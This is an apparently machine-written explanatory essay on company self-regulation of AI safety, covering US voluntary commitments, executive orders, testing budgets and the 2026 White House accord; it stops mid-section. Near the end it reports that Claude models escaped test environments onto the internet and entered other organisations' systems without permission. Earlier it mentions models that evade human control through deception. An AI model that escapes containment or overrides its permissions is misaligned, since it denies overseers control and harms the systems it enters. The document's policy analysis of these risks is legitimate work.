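# Company self-regulation as the main form of AI safety supervision in early industrial deployment

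## What does it mean for companies to supervise the safety of their own AI?

Company self-regulation of AI safety means that the businesses that build AI systems, and those that install them, do most of the safety checking themselves. They write the rules, run the tests, monitor the products in use and decide when something is ready to sell. This became the usual arrangement as AI moved from research trials into offices, vehicles and factories. Binding law exists, most fully in the European Union's AI Act, but governments have mostly encouraged companies to be careful and required little of them. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which six AI companies signed, is a prominent American example. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary.

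### Harms, developers and deployers

Safety here means keeping AI from causing serious harm in any of three ways. A system can fail at its job (an accident), a person can use a working system to hurt others (misuse), or a system can act against its operators' intent. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives examples of the last two: a model that lets a non-expert design a biological weapon, and a model that evades human control through deception. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes an accident in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona road in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object. The human whose job was to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Biased hiring software, copyright disputes and lost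 jobs are also real problems, but they raise different questions and fall outside safety in this sense.

A developer is a company that builds an AI system, and a deployer is a company that uses one in its own product or plant. One company can be both, as companies in the middle of a supply chain usually are.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They wrote "could" because developers have to take many precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. The capability definition is easier to apply because nobody has to decide first whether a model could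 be dangerous. Both definitions exclude a narrow program that only searches for toxic molecules, however dangerous it is.

### Five functions, four arrangements

Supervising the safety of an AI system requires setting a standard, testing the system against it, deciding whether to release the system, monitoring it in use, and sanctioning whoever breaks the rules. The standard can be a broad principle, such as that the system should be safe and secure, or a specific rule that names the test protocol.

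*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments can mix persuasion with penalties, divides the task into legislative, executive and judicial jobs. A company can write its own rules, watch for breaches, and punish them. A government that hands over one of these jobs need not hand over the others. The list of five splits the executive job more finely because AI products keep changing after sale. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the risk of a released model can shift as people find new ways to enhance it, so a good test result may mean little six months later.

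Four arrangements differ in who does these jobs. Under self-regulation, a company supervises its own products using rules it wrote or chose. Under industry self-discipline, the usual term in Chinese policy, companies agree on shared rules through a pledge, an association or a standards body. Under co-regulation, the law sets duties or goals, companies write and run the detailed rules, and a public authority can check and penalise the companies. Under direct government regulation, the authority writes the detailed rules and enforces them itself.

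| Function | Self-regulation | Industry self-discipline | Co-regulation | Direct government regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | The company | Companies jointly | Law sets the goal; companies write the detail | Legislature or agency |
| Test | The company, or a firm it hires | Each company, sometimes with a shared test | The company; the authority can check the results | Agency, or a laboratory it approves |
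| Monitor | The company | Each company, sometimes reporting to the group | The company keeps records; the authority can inspect them | Agency inspectors |
| Decide on release | The company | Each company, within the shared rules | Usually the company; the authority may be able to block or recall | Agency, where the law demands a licence |
| Sanction | The company disciplines staff or withdraws the product | The group expels a member or removes its certificate | The company first, then the authority | Agency and courts |

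People often confuse the first two columns. On the day of the accord, President Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told them "They're going to be policing each other". These are different arrangements, because only the second requires companies to have access to their rivals' test results.

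Real schemes can also fit more than one column, and hiring an outside auditor does not by itself move a company to a column further right. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If the company picks the auditor and nobody outside the company can act on the findings, the audit is still part of the company's own testing.

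### A camera on a brake line

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company that makes brake parts buys a camera system to spot cracked castings. The software company that sells the system built it by adapting a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. Such chains are common because, as Anderljung and colleagues explain, developers offer their models to all sectors at once, and other firms then build them into products, possibly including safety-critical ones. The parts maker is a deployer, while the software company is both a deployer of the model and the developer of the inspection system. The harm to avoid is an accident in which the system passes a cracked part and a brake fails some months later.

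Under self-regulation, the parts maker sets the standard. Suppose it wants to be 95 per cent sure that the camera misses fewer than one cracked casting in a thousand. It must then show the camera about 3,000 cracked castings without a miss, because a camera that misses exactly one in a thousand has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of catching all of *n* cracked castings, which falls below 0.05 at about *n* = 3,000. If one casting in 500 is cracked, the plant has to make 1.5 million castings to collect that many. A careful company could do this, or make cracked samples on purpose, but one in a hurry will probably accept the software company's own figures.

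Insiders have a real advantage in monitoring. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a quality manager at a drug company who suspected that laboratory staff were accepting odd test results without question, so he added understrength product to the samples to see whether they would catch it. Government inspectors had no legal authority to run such a test. The parts maker can do the same with a few cracked castings every week. It needs to keep testing because the AI developer may update the underlying model and the software company may pass the update on, which may change the miss rate without anyone at the plant touching the camera. The plant manager decides whether the system goes live. If it performs badly, the company can cancel the contract or discipline whoever skipped the checks, but pure self-regulation provides no further sanctions.

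Industry self-discipline would help most with the shortage of sample cracked castings. An association of parts makers could pool its members' samples, agree on an acceptable miss rate and certify systems that meet it. A member that ignored the agreement would lose the certificate but keep the customers that don't require one.

Food safety rules are a good model for co-regulation. Since 1996 the United States has required meat and poultry plants to write their own safety plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the system in detail. Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing, picks the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, and writes down how it will check the limits and what it will do when a reading exceeds one. The plant doesn't need approval in advance, but government inspectors can read the plan and the records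 and take samples. The plant breaks the law if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food. If a similar system covered cracked castings, the camera would be one control point in a plan that inspectors could read.

Under direct regulation, an agency would set the allowed miss rate, approve the camera or name the laboratory that does, and fine the plant for breaches. Even heavily regulated fields sometimes let makers certify their own machines instead. Direct regulation suits a braking system better than a general-purpose model. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same performance test as any other, because everybody knows what a brake is for. They doubt that a uniform test could work for a general-purpose model, because its uses are too many and change too fast.

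Different companies therefore supervise different layers of the system, which leaves a gap in supervision. The AI developer has perhaps never thought about brakes, and the parts maker cannot see inside the model, so each can supervise its own part in good faith while nobody tests the combination.

### Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation

Legal scholars studied arrangements of this kind long before AI. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed *enforced self-regulation*, in which the government compels each company to write safety rules that fit its own circumstances. After public interest groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company sets up an internal inspection group, and government inspectors spend most of their effort checking that this group is independent and tough. If management overrules the group, the group's director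 must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the approved rules is an offence under public law.

The word "enforced" therefore covers both the duty to write rules and the penalty for ignoring them. Ayres and Braithwaite want both because, they argue, companies are often better than government at finding their own faults but not necessarily more willing to act on them, especially when acting costs money. They reserve "coregulation" for schemes that an industry association runs under government oversight, whereas enforced self-regulation deals with one company at a time. One example of coregulation is an Australian supermarket code that gave shoppers an item free if the checkout scanner charged the wrong price. Both count as co-regulation in the broader sense, since in both a public authority backs rules that business wrote.

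*Meta-regulation* is the more general term. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) presents both meta-regulation and self-regulation as alternatives to "command-and-control" rules, which take discretion away from a business by threatening sanctions. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) defines meta-regulation as a deliberate effort to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations, or "regulation of self-regulation". The food plans are an example. Coglianese and Crum want something similar for AI, where companies would have to write and carry out a risk plan that regulators or outside auditors could examine.

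However, a weak regulator can also be described as practising meta-regulation. Coglianese reviewed a book that blamed meta-regulation for the failures of Australian electricity reform, and objected that the regulators it described had been passive and defensive, and had abdicated. A useful way to tell meta-regulation from abdication is to ask what the authority can do about a bad plan. Anderljung and colleagues argue that an authority overseeing frontier models would need a process for setting standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and some means of securing compliance. They call self-regulation an important first step but doubt that it will be enough. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, though not every co-author endorsed every claim.

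Governments can also try to influence companies without any such powers. *Incentive-led policy* uses money, market access, lighter duties or recognition instead of binding safety rules. A ministry might, for example, subsidise the brake maker's camera only if the camera holds the association's certificate. A company that declines loses only the subsidy, whereas it cannot refuse to pay a pollution charge. Coglianese and Lazer observe that such charges also require the regulator to measure each firm's performance to work out the bill. There is no comparable measure of unsafe AI, so incentives tend to be attached to things an official can see, such as a certificate or a completed test. Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*, a later web page with the same title as the book, argues for rewards on the grounds that industry leaders push standards up and then pull the laggards after them. But Braithwaite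 added a "pyramid of supports" to an existing pyramid of sanctions, while incentive-led policy largely leaves the sanctions out.

### Early supervision, late spread

*Early-stage industrial deployment* is the period when a technology is in paid use but accident data, standards, inspectors and court rulings are still scarce. AI can still be at this stage in 2026, even though more than a billion people use it, because the definition depends on supervision rather than how widely a technology is used. The stage also varies by product. There is a settled test for a car's brakes, whether or not they contain AI, but not for the general-purpose model behind a factory camera.

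There are certainly few openly accepted tests for the most capable models. In August 2026 the White House had a framework for vetting frontier models before release but no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). However good its tests may be, outside researchers cannot criticise them without reading them, and smaller developers cannot prepare for them. As for inspectors, Schuett and colleagues advised governments in 2024 to build up regulatory capacity urgently. They assumed, but did not measure, that regulators had limited expertise and access to information, and that many safety practices were still new.

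The most serious gap may be in accident records. Writing about food, Coglianese and Lazer could cite an official estimate that unsafe food caused 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year in the United States. Figures like these let researchers test whether company-written safety plans worked, and Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found less foodborne illness after the plans became compulsory. For AI, they could point to a voluntary repository of incidents kept by a private organisation, and they argued for replacing it with a mandatory, central system. A voluntary list can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many failures companies did not report.

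## Why did supervision fall to companies and not to governments?

Governments could have hired inspectors, developed open tests and kept accident records for AI sooner than they did. The usual explanations for why companies supervised themselves instead are that companies know more, public bodies are small, law is slow, early harms are hard to foresee, rival countries are racing each other, and companies lobby. All six are partly true. But they don't always justify letting companies continue to supervise themselves, and some would no longer apply if governments spent more.

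### Knowledge and access

A developer has the model, including versions the public never sees, the records of how customers use it, and most of the people who understand either. Outsiders can test the public version, but if they find no danger, they may just not have tried hard enough. A model's performance depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps, so testers have to try many set-ups to find the best one. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, they must also read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether a failure came from the model or from a badly written question.

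Companies keep much of this knowledge secret from competitors, and the government lacks it too. IFP describes briefings to policymakers as infrequent, high-level and sanitised. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks on its own. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, but that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. On this view, companies' greater knowledge is a good reason for them to run most of the tests, but a weak reason to let them make the final decision. Drug companies, for example, need approval to sell their medicines even though they know far more about them than any regulator does.

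Outside testers can also find many problems once they have access. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and its sister model Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute found. They list none from the institute's American counterpart. In both countries, however, testers need the companies' consent.

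### Public capacity

The American office that tests frontier models began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny", and the British institute has more than three times as many staff, by Transformer's count. Several groups have estimated the cost of a properly equipped American centre, including the Federation of American Scientists in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

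| Budget | US dollars a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, regular allocation | 10 million | ABC News |
| American centre, fiscal 2026, with a temporary loan | about 15 million | IFP |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 million | IFP |
| UK AI Security Institute | roughly 80 to 90 million | Worked out from ratios in ABC News and Transformer |
| Cost of everything the centre is supposed to do | up to 84 million | IFP |
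| Enlarged centre, excluding set-up costs | 67 to 155 million | FAS |

Leading developers each spend billions of dollars a year, far more than the highest figure in the table. IFP estimates that a technical employee at the American centre would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power.

In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News found. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, still posts new draft guidance and items on Chinese models on its updates page, so any halt may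 mostly affect findings on American models.

The lack of money is a choice, though, and reversing it would be fairly cheap. IFP compares its $84 million estimate to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science director has told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. But a House spending ceiling limited a 2026 bill on the centre to $20 million.

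More money alone would not move supervision out of companies' hands. The British institute has much more money than the American centre but still has no direct regulatory powers, and American AI companies have no legal duty to listen to the American centre. Small budgets explain why governments check AI badly, but not why they haven't given themselves the right to check it.

### Slow laws

Policy scholars use the term "pacing problem" for what the writer Larry Downes described, roughly, as technology changing exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, a paper by Hemphill and Longstreet for the Center for Growth and Opportunity, makes this problem central to its case for private rules. The record of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to early 2023, gives that case some support. Its members introduced at least four bills dealing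 with AI, and none became law.

An article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, puts the gap between the Wright brothers' first flight and the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration at about 50 years, and the gap between Edison's first power station and the Federal Power Commission at about the same. The aviation example overstates the delay, because Congress had already put pilots and aircraft under federal licensing in 1926, only 23 years after the first flight. The first binding rule can come much sooner than the agency that people remember.

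The pacing problem is also worse for specific requirements than for broad duties. A rule that developers must train their models with human feedback, an example given by Schuett and colleagues, could be obsolete within a few years. A duty to make models safe and secure would last much longer, but it would cost more to enforce because somebody has to judge whether each company has met it, and governments are short of experts who can do that.

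Governments can act quickly when they already have the power to do so. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the decision on Mythos and Fable to a struggle among people with influence over the president, in which the centre's evaluations seem to have mattered little. This is at least as strong an argument for better-informed government decisions as for leaving the decisions to companies.

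### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to say what should change. Hemphill and Longstreet quote his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

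People who want to wait can argue that if nobody knows which harms will appear, an early rule may ban something useful and miss the real danger. Those who want to act now can reply that changes become more expensive with time. A parts maker that has put an inspection camera on its brake production line could add a second human check cheaply in the first month. After it has let its inspectors go and rebuilt the line around the camera, the same requirement might cost ten times as much. If anyone can download a model's weights, adding controls later may be impossible, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

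A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a rule costs 10 units if a government imposes it today and fully prevents a certain harm. Waiting costs nothing if the harm turns out to be imaginary. If the harm is real, waiting costs 40 units to impose the rule late, plus 10 for the damage done in the meantime. If the probability that the harm is real is *p*, waiting costs 50*p* on average, so it is cheaper than acting today when *p* is below 20 per cent. If late control costs 190 units instead of 40, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Knowing which side of the threshold AI is on requires estimates of how likely the harm is and how fast the technology is becoming hard to change, which the dilemma doesn't supply. For frontier models, both estimates are guesses.

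The calculation also depends on the government learning something while it waits, but under self-regulation the company learns most. If a developer sees its model misbehave and keeps the logs private, the government may know little more in three years than it does today, while the technology has become more expensive to change. So anyone who favours waiting has a reason to support compulsory incident reports in the meantime. Collingridge similarly advised making decisions that are easy to correct and finding out about mistakes early.

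### Rivalry between states

Rivalry with China gives the American government another reason to require little of AI companies. If powerful AI brings wealth and military strength, and safety rules slow down whoever adopts them, a country that regulates alone will fall behind and its rival will build the dangerous systems anyway. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to keep America dominant in AI, and the title of Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) expresses the same worry about falling behind.

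The argument about international competition is hard to dismiss for a rule that would stop a company from training its best model for a year. It is much weaker for a rule that requires a few weeks of testing, or a report when something goes wrong. Requiring a brake factory to check its camera would not make any country lose a race for military power. IFP treats government testing as part of the competition, because it can show how far behind Chinese developers are and whether a foreign model contains a backdoor.

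Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. If both governments accept it, neither regulates, even if both would be safer under rules that bound them both. An agreement could fix this in principle, and Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that are international in scope. But neither side will have much reason to trust an agreement until it can check what the other is doing. Rivalry can't be the whole explanation for self-regulation, though, because Britain also relies on companies' cooperation and is far less of a contender at the frontier.

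### Company influence

Companies also influence how much governments require of them. California's bill SB 1047 originally proposed a new state division that could set and enforce standards for AI developers. Industry opposed it, and the bill changed dramatically, according to *A high voltage vision to regulate AI*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The governor vetoed the final version in September 2024. CEPA expected Republican opposition and industry lobbying to block anything similar in Congress, and thought self-regulation would win support more easily.

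It is difficult to establish how much the lobbying mattered. Disclosure filings in the United States show what a company spent on lobbying but not what the money changed. CEPA acknowledges that some of the criticism of SB 1047 was reasonable, and Republicans opposed regulation long before AI companies existed. Companies also do not always lobby for a weaker state. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, although a bigger centre with no power to block a release would perhaps place little burden on OpenAI.

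Defenders of self-regulation also worry about corporate influence. City Journal warns that whoever has "the deepest pockets" could capture a new regulator, as has happened in other industries. But self-regulation lets the same companies write the rules directly.

### The positive case for self-regulation

In a paper that City Journal summarises and endorses, Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that self-regulation also has merits of its own. Industry can revise its rules as fast as it revises its products. Legislatures tend to do too much and then too little, because coalitions break up and technical definitions go out of date, so that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Recent Supreme Court decisions have also weakened federal agencies. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear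 statutes, so a new AI regulator could spend years in court over what its own law means.

Gavoor argues that firms adopt voluntary rules partly to keep the government out, and that the pressure for outside regulation falls when those rules work. A company that fears a heavy-handed law therefore has a selfish reason to be careful and to want its competitors to be careful too. Hemphill and Longstreet add that voluntary standards can spread across borders without one government claiming authority over another's companies.

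This is a serious argument, but it works only while the threat of regulation is believable. According to City Journal, political momentum for new rules is probably unstoppable, which would make the threat real. Yet Gavoor also suggests that writing industry's rules into federal law could help override conflicting state laws. If Congress overrode the states and added no federal penalties, it would remove much of the pressure that is supposed to keep companies honest. Hemphill and Longstreet concede that voluntary rules lack effective enforcement and can make bad behaviour look respectable.

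Perhaps for this reason, both defences include a role for government. They cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that audits American stockbrokers and can punish them. Its members fund it through fees and fines, but its authority comes from the government. City Journal proposes a similar body for digital technology. Industry would design it, and Congress would give it enforcement powers. Hemphill and Longstreet recommend combining self-regulation with public rules, and want Congress to endorse a core set of AI principles. These proposals are closer to co-regulation than to the White House accord.

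Private bodies with public powers also have some of the problems of government, and they can be hard to hold to account as either private or public institutions. Hemphill and Longstreet cite a complaint from the conservative Heritage Foundation that FINRA lacks the due process and transparency people expect from a regulator.

### Wheeler's case against it

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the opposing case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). He wants to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), published after the White House accord, he objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

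The objection matters even if every company is honest. Suppose the supplier of the brake camera defines a defect as a crack longer than two millimetres. It could report a perfect record, and an auditor could confirm it, while castings with shorter cracks went out to customers. A developer that chooses which dangers to test for has the same freedom, so it deserves little credit for keeping promises whose scope it set itself.

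Competition makes this worse, in Wheeler's view. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he co-wrote for Brookings in 2024, predicts a "race to the bottom" without enforceable standards that apply to everyone. Some firms cut corners for profit, and the rest of society bears the consequences. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement is too slow for technology markets. Antitrust and safety cases involve different questions, so their argument is only suggestive for AI safety, but a lawsuit is an even worse remedy for a death or an attack than for an inflated price.

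Wheeler's position also has a problem, because Coglianese and Crum's doubts about a uniform test for general-purpose models apply to a uniform safety standard too. A bad standard would lead every company to make the same mistake. Wheeler and Gavoor therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both could accept companies working out the technical detail, but Gavoor expects the threat of a law to make them do it properly, while Wheeler wants an enforceable obligation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is closer to Wheeler's view, arguing that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

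### Temporary and permanent reasons

A reason for self-regulation is temporary if one can name a change that would end it. A legislature can end a shortage of public money by voting for a larger budget. Governments learn more about harms as incident records accumulate, provided that companies have to share them. Rivalry between states could last for decades, but an agreement that both sides could verify would make it a much weaker reason for self-regulation. These reasons can justify leaving companies in charge for a while, but a government should use that time to hire testers and collect reports. If it does neither, the reasons will be just as strong in ten years, and the technology will be harder to change.

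Schuett and colleagues propose a transition in which governments would first require developers to follow broad safety principles, with regulators and outside parties closely monitoring compliance, and would move towards specific rules as knowledge and public expertise grew. Even the first stage is compulsory, so the plan supports letting companies work out the details but not relying on purely voluntary pledges. It also depends on stated assumptions, including that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. If that is wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, more specific rules from the start might be better.

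Two of the reasons look permanent. Developers will always learn about their own products first, and engineers will always be able to change a model faster than a legislature can change a law. These reasons support giving companies a lasting role in testing and in writing technical rules, but not letting them decide alone whether a breach deserves a penalty. As Ayres and Braithwaite argued, a company that finds its own faults may still not want to fix them. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are out of line with the public interest. Anyone arguing for permanent, purely voluntary supervision would have to show that this assumption is wrong, or that customers, insurers and courts compensate for the misaligned incentives.

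The European Union faced the same technology and the same gap in knowledge, but in 2024 it passed the AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act left much of the practical work with the companies, as the permanent reasons would suggest, but made that work a legal duty. So governments had an alternative to voluntary pledges. Company influence helps to explain why some of them didn't take it, but it can't justify the decision, and it may well persist after the reasons that can justify it no longer apply.

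## How did the United States come to rely on voluntary commitments?

American officials first presented voluntary commitments as a stopgap until Congress passed a law, but Congress did not pass one. By 2026 a new administration had cancelled the federal order that required developers to report their safety tests, and was collecting its own pledges.

### The 2023 commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on safety (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). On 21 July those four companies, with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to the same list of promises. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total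 to sixteen.

The companies first promised red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it could do. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, their own staff and outsiders would test for misuse, risks to society and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish reports on each major new model's abilities and limits. The remaining promises were to label AI-generated sound and images, study social harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like disease and climate change.

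A developer with a new model would ask biologists to try to get its help with a biological weapon, ask security specialists to try to make it write code for a cyberattack, and publish some of the findings. But the companies did not agree on how many testers to use, how long to test, or what result would be bad enough to stop a release. A company could arguably keep its commitment even if it found a serious danger, described it in its report and released the model anyway.

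The promises that mentioned particular models also covered only generative models that were more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded models that millions of people were already using. No one defined "overall more powerful", so a model that was much better than GPT-4 at virology but worse at most other things might not have counted.

On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press also pointed out, in a story PBS ran as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some promises involved third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

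These weaknesses mattered less if the pledges were going to be brief. The companies intended to keep them in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the text with a summary, records that the administration was also preparing an executive order and meant to pursue bipartisan legislation. Seeking pledges first was sensible because they were faster to obtain than legislation. Officials got them less than three months after the May meeting, while the European Union needed about three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

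### A short-lived reporting duty

Biden signed the promised executive order on 30 October 2023. It turned part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Any developer training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its protections for the model's weights, and the model's results in red-team tests.

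A developer could work out in advance whether the duty applied. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold of 10²⁶. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations and stay under the threshold.

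The order did not let the government block a release, so even at its strongest, the federal approach gave officials information but left release decisions to companies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for regular reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, he ordered officials to find and undo measures taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. The 2023 commitments survived, at least formally, because a president cannot revoke a company's promise. But the companies no longer had to report test results to the federal government, and the officials who had negotiated the commitments had left.

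### Action against state rules

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 contained more than 90 recommendations, nearly all for federal agencies, and placed no new safety duties on developers. It assigned the federal testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It recommended research into how models work internally and how to control them. It also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when allocating discretionary funding, and give less to states whose rules were burdensome.

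By then states had become the most likely source of such duties. Earlier that July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so supporters of a ban had to look for another way to limit state laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would list the laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. White House officials would draft a federal law to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

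Only a court or Congress can cancel a state law, so the executive order worked through lawsuits, money and a request for legislation. There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, since a small developer may struggle to follow dozens of different state rules that a large one can hand to its lawyers. But in December 2025 there was no national standard to replace the state rules. If the task force had won every case the next day, the only remaining constraints on developers would have been their own promises and any general law on fraud and injury that already applied.

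### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration next asked for access to powerful models before their public release. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a two-stage process. First, officials use classified benchmarks (secret sets of test tasks) to determine which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Then the developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. By its express terms, the order does not create a licensing system, so a developer does not legally need anyone's permission to release a covered model.

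This threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas Biden's was based on how much computing went into it. That is an improvement, because a model with dangerous abilities can be covered even if it took little computing to train. But developers can no longer calculate in advance whether a model will be covered. There is good reason to keep test questions secret when they would teach someone how to make a weapon, and developers could also train their models to do well on tests they had seen. It's harder to justify secrecy about the general method, such as which kinds of danger the tests cover and roughly how high a model must score to be covered.

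The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers two days is still taking part in the scheme and can say it cooperates with government testing. Even the full period is short. If testers spend three weeks finding the best tools and prompts for a model and discover a serious flaw on day 25, the developer has five days to fix it unless it chooses to postpone the launch. A review that took many months, however, could last longer than the model stays at the frontier, and fewer companies would volunteer for it.

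The arrangement may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The administration restricted Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 without a licensing law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration already does. A developer that expects officials to delay its model anyway has a reason to offer them early access.

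If that is right, the United States has something like a licensing system without the safeguards that make licensing fair. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Informal pressure gives companies none of these, and the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

Publishing the framework that resulted from the order would help with this. A coalition asked for publication in a letter in September 2026, but the White House had already indicated in August that it had no plans to publish the framework. A redacted version would probably be enough for most purposes, since it could leave out the test questions and still let outside researchers debate whether the categories were right.

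### The White House accord

By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among those who agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents too, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* explains that Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Another pledge was therefore the easiest thing for everyone to agree on.

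Trump and six executives signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump posted it on Truth Social as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term.

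The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of controls and audits, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

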